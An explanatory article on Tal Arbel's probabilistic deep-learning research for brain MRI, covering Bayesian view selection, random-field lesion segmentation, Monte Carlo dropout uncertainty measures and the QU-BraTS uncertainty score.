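# Tal Arbel's research on probabilistic deep learning for medical images

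## From Bayesian object recognition to deep networks for brain scans

Tal Arbel is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal. She directs the Probabilistic Vision Group there and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under Canada's national AI strategy, at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to its own page, *Probabilistic Vision Group*, the group dates from 2001 and develops probabilistic machine learning for images, with applications in neurology and neurosurgery. Its software reads brain scans, mostly of people with multiple sclerosis (MS) or brain tumours, and attaches a probability to what it finds. Arbel's first papers, in the mid-1990s, dealt with blocks, toys and an alarm clock, but they already addressed how much confidence a single image can justify.

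### Scans, lesions and two kinds of uncertainty

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional image made of voxels, small boxes that correspond to the pixels of a photograph. A scanner can image the same brain with different settings, known as sequences, each of which brings out different tissue. Clinical trials in MS often use five images: T1-weighted images before and after the injection of a contrast agent, a T2-weighted image, a proton density image, and a FLAIR image, which resembles T2 but darkens the fluid around the brain. Each voxel then has five brightness values.

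In MS, inflammation strips the protective sheath from nerve fibres and leaves patches of damage called lesions. T2 lesions appear bright on T2-weighted scans. Gadolinium-enhancing (Gad) lesions appear bright only after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that leaks into the brain where inflammation has opened the barrier between blood and tissue. They usually stay bright for less than six months, so they indicate current disease activity. Drug trials count Gad lesions, and new or enlarging T2 lesions, to judge whether a treatment works. A brain tumour, by contrast, is often one large mass with several parts, such as swelling around a core that takes up contrast agent, and each part needs its own label.

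Segmentation means labelling every voxel, for example as lesion or not lesion. Detection means finding and counting whole lesions, whatever their exact outline. A program that traces one big lesion almost perfectly and misses four tiny ones does well at segmentation but badly at detection, which is the task that matters for a trial that counts lesions.

For both tasks, a probabilistic method can give more than a yes or no. It computes a posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns (here the labels) given the data. Some of the uncertainty in the posterior is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. For example, a voxel on the edge of a lesion may contain both damaged and healthy tissue. The rest is epistemic, which means it is uncertainty about the model itself. A model trained on very few brainstem lesions should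 give uncertain predictions about a lesion there, and more training scans would reduce that uncertainty.

### Recognising an object from several sides

Arbel began this work with Frank Ferrie, also at McGill. *Informative Views and Sequential Recognition* (Arbel and Ferrie, 1995), a technical report that became a conference paper in 1996, describes a method for recognizing objects with a laser range-finder on a robot arm. The range-finder measured an object from one side, software fitted simple rounded solids to the measurements, and the method compared the fitted shapes with a database of known objects. It gave every candidate, not just the best match, a degree of belief, calculated by multiplying the candidate's prior probability by a bell-curve term that shrinks as the measured shape departs from the stored one. The width of the curve reflected errors in both the measurement and the stored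 model. Arbel and Ferrie called a view "informative" if it left one clear winner.

One test used nine views, 40 degrees apart, to distinguish a square block from a similar block with rounded edges. The object was the square block, but the first view strongly favoured the rounded one (5.8 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.0 × 10⁻¹³). Five later views supported only the square block and three supported neither. Arbel and Ferrie had no way to normalise beliefs across views, so they could not compare the size of a belief in one view with its size in another. Instead, they gave a candidate one point each time its belief passed a threshold, and the square block won six to one. This method was crude, because it counted the misleading first view as a draw despite the large difference between the two beliefs. But multiplying the raw beliefs would have been worse here, since any view that gave zero to both candidates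 would have erased the evidence from all earlier views.

By the end of the decade they had replaced the points with Bayes' rule proper. As Arbel and Ferrie, in *Interactive Visual Dialog* (2000), set it out, the posterior after one view becomes the prior for the next:

p(object | all views so far) ∝ p(object | earlier views) × p(newest view | object)

In an example with invented numbers, an object is equally likely at the start to be a teddy bear or a toy dinosaur. A bear would produce the first view with probability 0.6 and a dinosaur with probability 0.4, so the posterior is 0.6 for the bear and 0.4 for the dinosaur. If the next view has probability 0.9 for a bear and 0.1 for a dinosaur, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, and rescaling them to add up to one gives the bear a probability of 0.93. If the second view had instead shown the back, where the two toys look the same, both probabilities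 would have been multiplied by the same number and the posterior would not have changed.

Entropy measures that difference. It is the sum of p × log(1/p) over the candidates, and it is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. In the example, entropy is 0.97 bits after the first view. The good second view lowers it to 0.36 and the view of the back leaves it at 0.97, so the next view should be of the side where the toys differ.

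In *Viewpoint Selection by Navigation Through Entropy Maps* (1999), Arbel and Ferrie used this to steer a moving camera. An entropy map records how ambiguous recognition of each known object was from each viewing position during training, so the system looks up a good next view instead of working one out from scratch. The 2000 paper applied the idea to an imagined supermarket checkout with 25 household products. A person sweeps an item past a fixed camera, and the program displays the most likely candidates, each from its least ambiguous side. The person then turns the item to match the picture, and the cycle repeats until the entropy falls below one millionth.

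In the published examples, the program needed two sweeps to identify a bottle of drain cleaner and three to identify a teddy bear. After the first sweep of the bear, it put most of its confidence in the wrong object, but the accumulated evidence from later sweeps corrected the error. Without the displayed guidance, the program needed several more rounds to identify the bear because the camera kept catching it from angles where it was indistinguishable from a dinosaur doll. These are only a few examples, and Arbel and Ferrie give no success rate across the 25 products.

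### Neighbouring voxels as evidence: random fields

Because a brain lesion can't be viewed from another angle, extra evidence about it has to come from neighbouring voxels, other MRI sequences, or scans taken at other times. Through the first half of the 2010s, Arbel's group used random fields to combine these sources.

A random field is a graphical model, a network of unknowns with links between those that directly influence one another. Each unknown here is the label of one voxel. One term in the model relates each label to its voxel's brightness, and other terms relate it to the neighbouring labels, because tissue comes in clumps and a lone "lesion" voxel in healthy tissue is probably noise. Multiplying the terms together and rescaling the product gives a joint posterior over all the labels.

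Subbanna, Francis and colleagues (2011), in *Adapted MRF Segmentation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions Using Local Contextual Information*, built a Markov random field of this type. Each voxel had ten neighbours, eight in its own slice and one each above and below. The model used the neighbours' labels and the differences in brightness between a voxel and its neighbours, which are less affected than absolute brightness when the scanner's signal drifts across the head. The group also split the brain into regions and fitted each separately. They tested the method on 25 scans, using the consensus of five experts as the reference. The average Dice score, which measures overlap between two outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.64, against 0.57 for an earlier method from the group and 0.47 for a well-known method from outside it. Scores for individual scans ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Many of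 the false positives were at the bottom of the temporal lobe, where image artefacts are common and the experts themselves disagreed.

Arbel applied similar methods to tumours. A computer-science bibliography, *Tal Arbel*, lists papers from 2013 and 2014 that use Markov fields for tumour segmentation. The 2014 method passes information back and forth between single voxels and their wider context.

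A plain Markov field handles small lesions poorly, and a Gad lesion can be as small as three voxels. The usual neighbour term adds a fixed penalty wherever two adjacent labels differ. If each voxel has six neighbours, one per face, three lesion voxels in a row touch healthy tissue on 14 faces, which adds nearly five penalties per voxel. A cube of 125 lesion voxels has 150 such faces, or 1.2 per voxel. The penalty per voxel is therefore about four times as high for the small lesion, and the model favours labelling its voxels as healthy unless they are very bright.

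A conditional random field eases this by letting the neighbour terms depend on the image. If two adjacent voxels look like the edge of a lesion, the model need not penalise them for having different labels. Karimaghaloo, Shah and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Detection of Gadolinium-Enhancing Multiple Sclerosis Lesions in Brain MRI*, applied the idea to Gad lesions. The great majority of bright voxels in these scans are normal structures, mainly blood vessels. On 80 sets of trial scans, they found 98% of the lesions and reported a low count of false positives.

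The next version came from Karimaghaloo, Rivaz and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Voxel, Texture and Temporal Conditional Random Fields*. Its first stage has this form, with Y for all the labels and X for all the image data:

P(Y | X) = (1/Z) exp[−(single-voxel terms + pair terms + smoothing + triplet terms)]

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each single, pair and triplet term is the negative logarithm of a probability, which a random forest (a large set of decision trees) estimates from the brightness of the voxels concerned. The smoothing term is the old fixed penalty, and training sets the weight of every term. The group tuned this stage to catch nearly everything, accepting false alarms as a result.

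The second stage takes each cluster of suspected lesion voxels, draws a box around it with a two-voxel margin, and describes the texture inside with features that do not change when the image is rotated. It then looks up the 100 most similar boxes in a dictionary of past detections. The more of those that were real lesions, the more likely the cluster is to be one. If there is a scan from six months earlier or later, the model compares the same spot on both dates, because a blood vessel looks much the same each time, while a Gad lesion has usually appeared or faded.

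Karimaghaloo and colleagues trained the model on 1,760 scans from 160 centres and tested it on 120 scans from a different trial, which is a fairer test than holding back part of the same data. Two trained experts had labelled the scans and resolved their disagreements. The single-date model found 93% of 231 lesions, with 0.77 false detections per scan. A plain Markov field found 78%, with 0.80 false detections per scan, and the researchers attribute this gap in detection to over-smoothing of small lesions. However, all the methods in this comparison used a mask of the newly enhancing voxels, which a single scan would not provide. Adding the second date left the detection rate unchanged and cut false detections to 0.60 per scan.

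The results by size show where the difficulty lies:

| Size in voxels | Lesions | Share found | Share of detections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 64 | 89% | 37% |
| 6–10 | 44 | 93% | 55% |
| 11–20 | 35 | 94% | 82% |
| 21–50 | 53 | 100% | 91% |
| Over 50 | 35 | 100% | 100% |

For the smallest lesions, nearly two-thirds of the model's detections were false. The scoring rule was also strictest for these lesions. A lesion counted as found only if the model labelled at least three of its voxels correctly, so in a three-voxel lesion it had to get all three right.

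*Temporal Hierarchical Adaptive Texture CRF* (Karimaghaloo, Rivaz and colleagues, 2015) presents the fullest version of the method. Trained on 2,380 scans and tested on 120 from a separate trial, the model detected 95% of lesions, with an average of half a false lesion per scan; one detection in five was false. The 98% detection rate reported in 2012 came from different scans, so the lower figure does not mean that the method got worse. After a person reviewed the model's labels, those labels also separated the treatment arms of a real trial better than fully manual labels did, a result closer to what a drug company would care about.

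### The drug trials, Douglas Arnold and NeuroRx

Academic groups rarely have thousands of MS scans from dozens of hospitals. Arbel's group is linked to such data through Douglas Arnold, a McGill neurologist who co-authored most of its MS papers. MS Canada's *Dr. Douglas Arnold* describes him as president of NeuroRx Research, a Montreal contractor that handles imaging for MS drug trials, and the 2013 paper gives the company's address as his. The trials behind the group's papers are multi-centre trials of this kind. NeuroRx processed about 9,000 scans under Arnold's supervision for the trials of ocrelizumab, the first drug approved for primary progressive MS, according to The Neuro's *Developing the first effective drug for progressive MS*.

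The Neuro's *AI key to finding MS biomarkers* describes a later international project, begun in 2017, that pooled data on a larger scale to find signs in MRI that predict MS progression. Arnold and his colleagues gathered tens of thousands of scans, Louis Collins of McGill worked on making them comparable, and Arbel's team developed the learning methods. Drug companies kept proprietary rights over much of the data, so outside researchers could access it only on request and for related projects. This makes the group's results from these data hard for others to reproduce.

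The group also states that its graphical-model algorithms for MS lesions helped to analyse the trials behind "most of the new multiple sclerosis drugs currently used worldwide". *New/Enlarging T2 Lesions in a Progressive Multiple Sclerosis Trial Cohort*, an outside study led from the Cleveland Clinic, supports part of this claim. It reports that SPRINT-MS, a phase 2 trial of the drug ibudilast, counted lesions with a method that Colm Elliott, Arnold, Collins and Arbel published in 2013. The method classifies voxels by Bayesian probability, then passes whole candidate lesions to a random forest, and a human expert checks the result. It flagged new or enlarging lesions on 19.7% of 887 pairs of scans, while a neuroradiologist reading in the ordinary way found them on 5.2%. A second neuroradiologist, who knew about the discrepancy, reviewed seven disputed pairs with better viewing tools and arrived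 at counts close to the software's.

So at least one trial used the group's work, which seems to have detected real lesions that routine reading misses. The confirmation is not fully independent, since two of the study's authors were at NeuroRx, and one phase 2 trial is not enough to support the word "most". The claim is still plausible. NeuroRx Research lists Elliott among its scientists and says that it combines automatic segmentation with expert supervision, so an algorithm from Arbel's group could be used in many trials without anyone naming it in the published results. The Neuro's account of the ocrelizumab trials, for example, names no algorithm. Arnold also reports holding equity in NeuroRx in the disclosures to a conference abstract, *Automated MR image analysis*. Clario announced its purchase of NeuroRx in March 2025, according to its *Multiple sclerosis* page.

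### The turn to deep networks

People decide what evidence a random field uses. Karimaghaloo and colleagues, for example, chose the texture descriptors, the size of the box and the groups of voxels that could interact. A deep network learns such features from labelled scans and can use information from far beyond a voxel's immediate neighbours. The publication list on McGill University's *Tal Arbel* page shows that the group took up deep networks quickly. In 2017 Andrew Jesson and Arbel entered a 3D convolutional network in BraTS, the annual brain tumour segmentation challenge. By 2018 the list includes a 3D U-Net for tumours (a network that shrinks the image to gather context, then restores it to full size to label each voxel), a network that synthesises missing MRI sequences, and another that predicts future MS activity from a first scan.

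Deep networks improved accuracy. In an abstract on Mila's *Tal Arbel* page, Arbel and her co-authors later described them as the state of the art in imaging challenges, including BraTS. They also warned that the networks' errors hinder clinical use, and suggested that reporting uncertainty would let doctors review the most uncertain regions.

An ordinary segmentation network gives each voxel a score between 0 and 1. But the score comes from a single set of learned weights, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty, and there is no guarantee that 90% of the lesions scored 0.9 on a new hospital's scans are real. Once a cut-off has turned the scores into an outline, a lesion that barely passed looks the same as an obvious one. Random fields had not fully solved this either. The 2013 model used an algorithm called graph cuts to return only the most probable labelling, but it did define a posterior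 over all labellings, so probabilities with a clear meaning were available to anyone who wanted them. With deep networks, the group had to find another way to obtain such probabilities, and it published its first paper on the problem in 2018.

Arbel's latest work moves towards general-purpose models. The bibliography lists a September 2025 paper on a foundation model for 3D brain MRI, trained across several neurological diseases without relying on expert labels. Davidson (2026), in *The new frontier of AI and neurology*, reports that Arbel's team is building such models to combine scans with a patient's demographics and clinical history, aiming to predict whose disease will progress quickly.

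## How a network estimates its own uncertainty

The group's 2018 paper used Monte Carlo dropout, which produces many different answers from one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, had shown that the method requires no change to the network or its training, and that the spread of the answers has a Bayesian interpretation. Researchers still dispute how good that interpretation is.

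### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. At each training step the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally dropout is off once training ends, and the same scan then always produces the same output. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
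2. Run a new scan through it with a random set of units switched off, and record the lesion probability at each voxel.
3. Repeat with a fresh random set each time, for T passes in all.
4. Average the T probabilities to get the prediction, and use their variation to measure the uncertainty.

The Bayesian interpretation concerns the network's weights, W. An ideal prediction for a scan x would not depend on a single set of weights. It would average over all possible sets, giving more say to those that are more probable in light of the training data:

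p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | data) dW

The last factor is the posterior over weights, and for a network of any useful size nobody can compute it. Variational inference gets around this by choosing a simpler distribution, q(W), and adjusting it to lie as close to the posterior as possible. "Close" here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it comes to the same thing as minimising

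−E_q[log p(training labels | training scans, W)] + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The first term is large when weights drawn from q fit the training data badly. The second keeps q near the prior, p(W).

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q in which each draw is one set of weights with units randomly switched off, which is exactly what dropout produces. Ordinary dropout training estimates the first term, using one random draw per example, and weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) serves as the second. Anyone who has trained a network this way has therefore already fitted q, and each pass in step 2 is a draw from it. Gal and Ghahramani tested this on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary network made nonsensical predictions with high confidence. Predictions with Monte Carlo dropout were also nonsensical, but their estimated uncertainty was large.

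Others doubt that q approximates the posterior well. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), the medical-imaging researchers Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues worked through a toy model with ten weights. Switching each weight on or off gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. None of these was the true model, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. That alone may not matter much, since any finite collection of models has the same defect. Their more serious objection is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the user picks, often to maximise accuracy. That rate stays fixed as data accumulate, although a real posterior would narrow.

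Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a related fault in practice. They fitted networks to noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. Two fully Bayesian methods gave wide error bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout gave a band of roughly constant width everywhere. This finding may not carry over to brain scans, because it conflicts with the Mauna Loa result and the networks were tiny (two layers of 32 units). Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

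When they pooled several dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, the band did widen in the gap. A deep ensemble works on the same principle, measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among several separately trained networks. The networks learn similar answers where training examples are plentiful but can differ elsewhere. This method requires several training runs instead of one.

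### Four measures of uncertainty

In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018), Nair, Precup and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to a 3D network that segments T2 lesions. They compared four measures of uncertainty at each voxel. A journal version followed in 2020.

One of them, the prediction variance, is something the network learns to output. Alongside its usual output F, the network produces a variance V for each voxel, and training adds random noise of that size before converting the result to a probability:

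p = sigmoid(F + noise), where the noise has mean 0 and variance V

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network learns to estimate V without being given correct values for it. Training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and a large V reduces that penalty, so the network learns to raise V where the labels are hard to predict. This measure therefore mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

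The other three come from the dropout passes. If p_t is the lesion probability in pass t, and p̄ is the average over all T passes, then:

- sample variance = (1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)²
- predictive entropy = H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)
- mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p_t)

Entropy is the quantity that Arbel and Ferrie used to choose camera views, here with natural logarithms, so its maximum for two classes is 0.693 instead of one bit. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes, which leaves only the part that comes from disagreement between them. Three invented voxels, with ten passes each, show the difference:

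| Lesion probability in the ten passes | Sample variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five at 0.01, five at 0.99 | 0.240 | 0.693 | 0.637 |

The second and third voxels have the same average and the same entropy, but different kinds of uncertainty. In the second, every version of the network gives a probability near 0.5, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the third, half the versions give a probability near 0 and the other half near 1, so it is epistemic. This interpretation is only as reliable as the dropout passes, because mutual information is zero if all ten make the same mistake.

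On real scans, the learned variance was high along tissue boundaries throughout the brain, including those between grey and white matter. The dropout measures were highest around the edges of lesions, although the sample variance was very small even there.

### Setting aside the least certain lesions

Nair and colleagues used scans from 1,064 people with relapsing-remitting MS, the form in which attacks alternate with recovery. They trained on 2,182 scans and kept 251 for validation and 251 for testing. They ran ten dropout passes per scan. An automatic method produced the reference labels, and human experts corrected them.

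If uncertainty tracks error, removing the most uncertain predictions should improve the score on the rest. It did. Setting aside just the 2% most uncertain lesions reduced both false positives and missed lesions among those that remained, and this held for all four measures. (A person would still have to look at the lesions set aside, a cost that the group later built into its QU-BraTS score for tumour segmentation.)

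The gain came from small lesions (3 to 10 voxels), which made up 40% of the total. Results got slightly worse for medium and large lesions. The network made few mistakes on those, so the filter mostly removed correct detections.

At the level of whole lesions, all four measures tended to rank the lesions in the same order. Nair and colleagues suggest that computing different statistics from the same passes may add no new information. Another explanation is how they turned voxel uncertainties into a lesion score.

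### Why large lesions look certain

For a lesion l made of voxels i, with voxel uncertainty U(i), the score is

U(l) = Σ ln U(i)

Nair and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Entropy for two classes never exceeds 0.693, and the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, so every extra voxel lowers the score, however uncertain that voxel is. If every voxel has an uncertainty of 0.5, a 5-voxel lesion scores about −3.5 and a 100-voxel lesion about −69, so the larger one appears far more certain only because of its size. A large lesion can even score lower than a small one whose voxels are all less uncertain. A 100-voxel lesion with the maximum entropy at every voxel scores about −37, while a 5-voxel lesion with an entropy of only 0.1 at every voxel scores about −12.

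Nair and colleagues consider the effect of lesion size reasonable. A large lesion has a long, uncertain border, but in their view the voxels inside it add up to overwhelming evidence that a lesion is there, while a small lesion offers less evidence. They are partly right, since a bright patch of 100 voxels is less likely to be noise than one of five. But adding the logarithms assumes that voxels within a lesion are independent, when neighbouring voxels share the same tissue and scanner artefacts. The group's own earlier random fields relied on that dependence. Adding the logarithms of entropies also amounts to multiplying the entropies, which has no clear meaning because entropies are not probabilities.

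The filtering result is harder to interpret because the network makes the most errors on small lesions, and the way the score is calculated automatically marks those lesions as uncertain. Part of the improvement might therefore have come from dropping the smallest candidates. A comparison with a filter based on size alone would show how much.

Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*, tested the score against alternatives, using an ensemble of five networks and 58 patients. They ranked each patient's predicted lesions by uncertainty and checked how well the ranking picked out false detections. As a group, the sums of logarithms did worst. The best measure ignored voxel uncertainties altogether and compared the outlines that the five networks drew:

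uncertainty = 1 − (1/K) Σ IoU(L, L_k)

L is the lesion outlined by the whole ensemble of K networks, and L_k is the same lesion outlined by network k. IoU, intersection over union, is the number of voxels in both outlines divided by the number in either. If four networks each have an IoU of 0.75 with the ensemble's outline and the fifth misses the lesion, the average IoU is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4.

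The margin was small, though. The new measure scored 42.65 and the plain average of voxel entropy scored 42.60, while a perfect ranking would have scored 43.22. Most of the benefit seems to come from not summing logarithms.

Lesion size is still related to uncertainty under the outline-based measure. Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of AI Uncertainty*, applied this measure to lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 206 patients, then tried to predict each lesion's uncertainty from 156 features of the lesion, the scan and the patient. Small or irregular lesions had higher uncertainty in every dataset. Some of this may again be arithmetic, since one missing voxel reduces the overlap of a 5-voxel lesion by a fifth and that of a 100-voxel lesion by a hundredth. But experts who label such lesions reported that similar factors lower their confidence, which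 supports a weaker version of Nair and colleagues' argument.

### Passing uncertainty to the next network

Medical image software often works in stages, with each network using the previous one's output without accounting for possible errors, so early mistakes spread. In *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference*, Mehta, Christinck and colleagues (2021) gave the second network the original scans, the first network's average output, and a map of the first network's uncertainty. The second network can then learn when to rely on the first network's output.

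They tested this on three pairs of tasks:

- In MS, the first network segments T2 lesions and the second segments them again, with the first attempt as a guide.
- For brain tumours, the first network synthesises a missing MRI sequence and the second segments the tumour.
- In Alzheimer's disease, the first network outlines the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks as the disease progresses. The second predicts scores on two cognitive tests, ADAS-13 (0 to 85, higher is worse) and MMSE (0 to 30, lower is worse).

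The two networks in each pair have to be trained separately. A network's uncertainty on scans it was trained on does not reflect its uncertainty on new ones, so a second network trained on uncertainty maps from the first network's training scans would learn from a kind of map it will never receive in use. For MS, Mehta and colleagues therefore used 40% of the data to train the first network, another 40% to train the second, and the last 20% for testing. For tumours, they split the training patients in two and produced each half's uncertainty maps with a network trained on the other half. Separate training is also necessary in practice because few datasets have labels for both stages on the same scans.

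They compared 20 dropout passes, a deep ensemble of five networks, and a combination of the two that yields 100 samples. Mehta (2023), in *Integrating Bayesian Deep Learning Uncertainties in Medical Image Analysis*, his McGill doctoral thesis, gives the full results. These are for the deep ensemble:

| Task | Scans only | With first network's output | With output and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
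| MS, all lesions (area under curve) | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| MS, small lesions (area under curve) | 0.670 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| Tumour core, FLAIR missing (Dice, %) | 73.9 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Tumour core, post-contrast T1 missing (Dice, %) | 50.3 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
| Enhancing tumour, post-contrast T1 missing (Dice, %) | 26.9 | 29.6 | 33.9 |
| ADAS-13 (typical error, points) | 7.87 | 7.69 | 7.34 |
| MMSE (typical error, points) | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.15 |

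Higher is better for the MS figures, which summarise the trade-off between finding lesions and raising false alarms, and lower is better for the two cognitive tests. The last column uses sample variance for tumours and all three sample-based measures for the other tasks.

The difference between the third and fourth columns shows the gain from adding uncertainty, which Mehta and colleagues put at 1 to 5%. The tumour and Alzheimer's gains in the table are statistically significant. They did not test the MS gains for significance because each training run took about four days, so those gains come from single runs with matched random seeds.

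In one tumour case, the synthesised FLAIR image had a false bright spot inside a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. The second network labelled the spot as swelling, which is anatomically impossible there. The uncertainty map was also bright at that spot, and the second network no longer made the mistake when it was given the map as an input. But an uncertainty map can't replace a missing scan. Without the real post-contrast image, the Dice score for enhancing tumour stayed at 34%, compared with 75% when only FLAIR was missing.

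Ensembles did better than dropout throughout. In MS, the ensemble's average output with no uncertainty map scored 0.860, almost as much as dropout with all three measures (0.865), so a good part of the improvement came from having five networks. Among the single measures, sample variance helped most. Mutual information from dropout, used alone, lowered the score for all MS lesions from 0.847 to 0.842. In theory, mutual information should isolate epistemic uncertainty, so the drop fits the doubts about how well dropout captures it.

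### Votes from a diffusion model

Dropout and ensembles both vary the network's weights. In a later paper from the group, *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), Favero, Saremi and colleagues instead varied the noise in the image. They used diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. In a conditional model, the noise removal also depends on a label, such as "melanoma" or "benign".

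To classify an image, the method adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise twice, once under each label. The label that gives the more accurate reconstruction gets a vote. The method does this 501 times with different noise and chooses the label with the most votes. It also computes the uncertainty from the split of the votes, using the same entropy formula as before. A vote of 480 to 21 has an entropy of 0.17, and a vote of 300 to 201 has an entropy of 0.67.

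Favero and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with or without fluid around the lungs, and on photographs of skin lesions that might be melanoma. Their best diffusion model for X-rays was right 86.1% of the time, against 91.6% for the best ordinary classifier. On skin lesions, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion further trained on medical images reached 94.8%, against 95.9%. Without that extra training, it was right less than half the time on both kinds of image. Favero and colleagues call the results competitive, which is fair for skin lesions but overstates the X-ray result.

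The uncertainty estimates tracked errors. With the most uncertain 45% of images removed, Stable Diffusion's accuracy rose to 100% on skin lesions and 95% on X-rays. However, a doctor would have to review the removed images, which are nearly half the total, and both test sets contained equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, a balance most clinics don't see.

The "for free" in the paper's full title means that estimating uncertainty requires no change to the model. The method still takes 3.72 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor. The weights stay the same through all 501 votes, so a model that has learned something wrong could vote almost unanimously for the wrong label. An ensemble might expose such an error, but Favero and colleagues do not compare their votes with one.

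## Testing whether the reported uncertainty is useful

Arbel makes a practical case for reporting uncertainty. In a 2019 conference talk in Montreal, she proposed sorting a network's findings into lesion, non-lesion and uncertain, so that clinicians could accept the confident ones and check the rest. "Uncertainty [estimates] build trust, and that enables faster review," she said, according to Ridley in *ISMRM*. Two months earlier, in NeurologyLive's *Tal Arbel, PhD* (2019), she said that many machine-learning techniques "are not regularly used in the clinic". She made the same case for uncertainty in ECTRIMS's *Artificial Intelligence in MS* (2024), saying that when her group's model is very confident, "it is more likely to be correct".

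For uncertainty to help in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The model's errors fall where its uncertainty is high.
2. It flags few of its correct answers.
3. Both of these hold for every group of patients.
4. Clinicians make better decisions when they see the uncertainty.

A test of reported uncertainty should measure both how many errors the model flags and how many correct answers it flags, since flagging correct answers wastes clinicians' time. If the test measured only one of these, a model could score perfectly by flagging everything or nothing, which would be useless in practice.

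### The QU-BraTS score

The BraTS tumour challenge included a contest for uncertainty estimates in 2019 and 2020. *QU-BraTS* (Mehta, Filos and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring method and the 2020 results. Arbel is one of the paper's three senior authors.

The score starts from Dice overlap. If TP is the number of tumour voxels that the network labels correctly, FP the number of healthy voxels that it labels as tumour, and FN the number of tumour voxels that it misses, then

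Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Each team submits a label and an uncertainty from 0 to 100 for every voxel. The evaluation software removes all voxels at or above an uncertainty threshold, recalculates Dice on the rest, and repeats this at lower and lower thresholds. Dice should rise if uncertainty is higher where the labels are wrong.

But the Dice score alone can be misleading. Suppose a network labels 80 tumour voxels correctly, adds 10 false ones and misses 10. Its Dice score is 160/180, or 0.89. If it gives high uncertainty to all 20 errors and also to 70 of the 80 correct voxels, removing the uncertain voxels leaves ten tumour voxels, all correct, and raises the Dice score to a perfect 1, but a clinician would still have to check nearly the whole tumour.

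A penalty for every removed voxel would not solve this, because it would also punish a method for flagging its mistakes. The QU-BraTS score therefore counts only the correct voxels that a threshold removes. It counts tumour and healthy tissue separately, since about 99.9% of the voxels are healthy and would otherwise swamp the rest. For each region of the tumour,

score = (AUC1 + (1 − AUC2) + (1 − AUC3)) / 3

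AUC1 is the area under the curve of Dice against the threshold. AUC2 is the area under the curve of the share of correctly labelled tumour voxels removed at each threshold, and AUC3 is the equivalent for correctly labelled healthy voxels.

Mehta and colleagues give figures for two example slices at thresholds of 100 (nothing removed), 75, 50 and 25. As an illustration, the trapezoid rule turns these into scores. It joins the four points with straight lines, and dividing the area by the width of the range, 75, gives the average height of each curve:

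| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice at 100, 75, 50, 25 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.965, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.955, 0.97, 0.975 |
| Correct tumour voxels removed | 0, 0, 5%, 10% | 0, 0, 15%, 25% |
| Correct healthy voxels removed | 0, 0.15%, 0.16%, 0.19% | 0, 0.15%, 0.26%, 0.96% |
| AUC1 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| AUC2 | 0.033 | 0.092 |
| AUC3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Score | 0.975 | 0.954 |

Example 2 ends with the higher Dice but gets the lower score. Nearly all of the difference in score comes from AUC2, because example 2 reached its final Dice by discarding a quarter of its correctly labelled tumour voxels.

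### What the 2020 challenge found

Fourteen teams took part. They had scans from 369 patients for training, and the organisers ranked them on 166 others, separately for each patient and each of three tumour regions. Teams whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. The table gives six of the teams:

| Team | Rank on the full score | Rank on the Dice curve alone | Segmentation rank (78 teams) |
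|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| UmU | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| DSI_Med | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| QTIM | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| nsu_btr | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Alpaca | 7 | 2 | 10 |

Good segmentation and good uncertainty did not always go together. DSI_Med and nsu_btr tied at segmentation but came second and fifth on uncertainty.

Alpaca's result shows why the penalties matter. The team's method came second on the Dice curve alone, even though a clinician using it would have had to review all the healthy tissue in the brain. The team computed uncertainty as 100 minus the tumour probability in per cent, so clearly healthy tissue, with a tumour probability near zero, got an uncertainty near 100.

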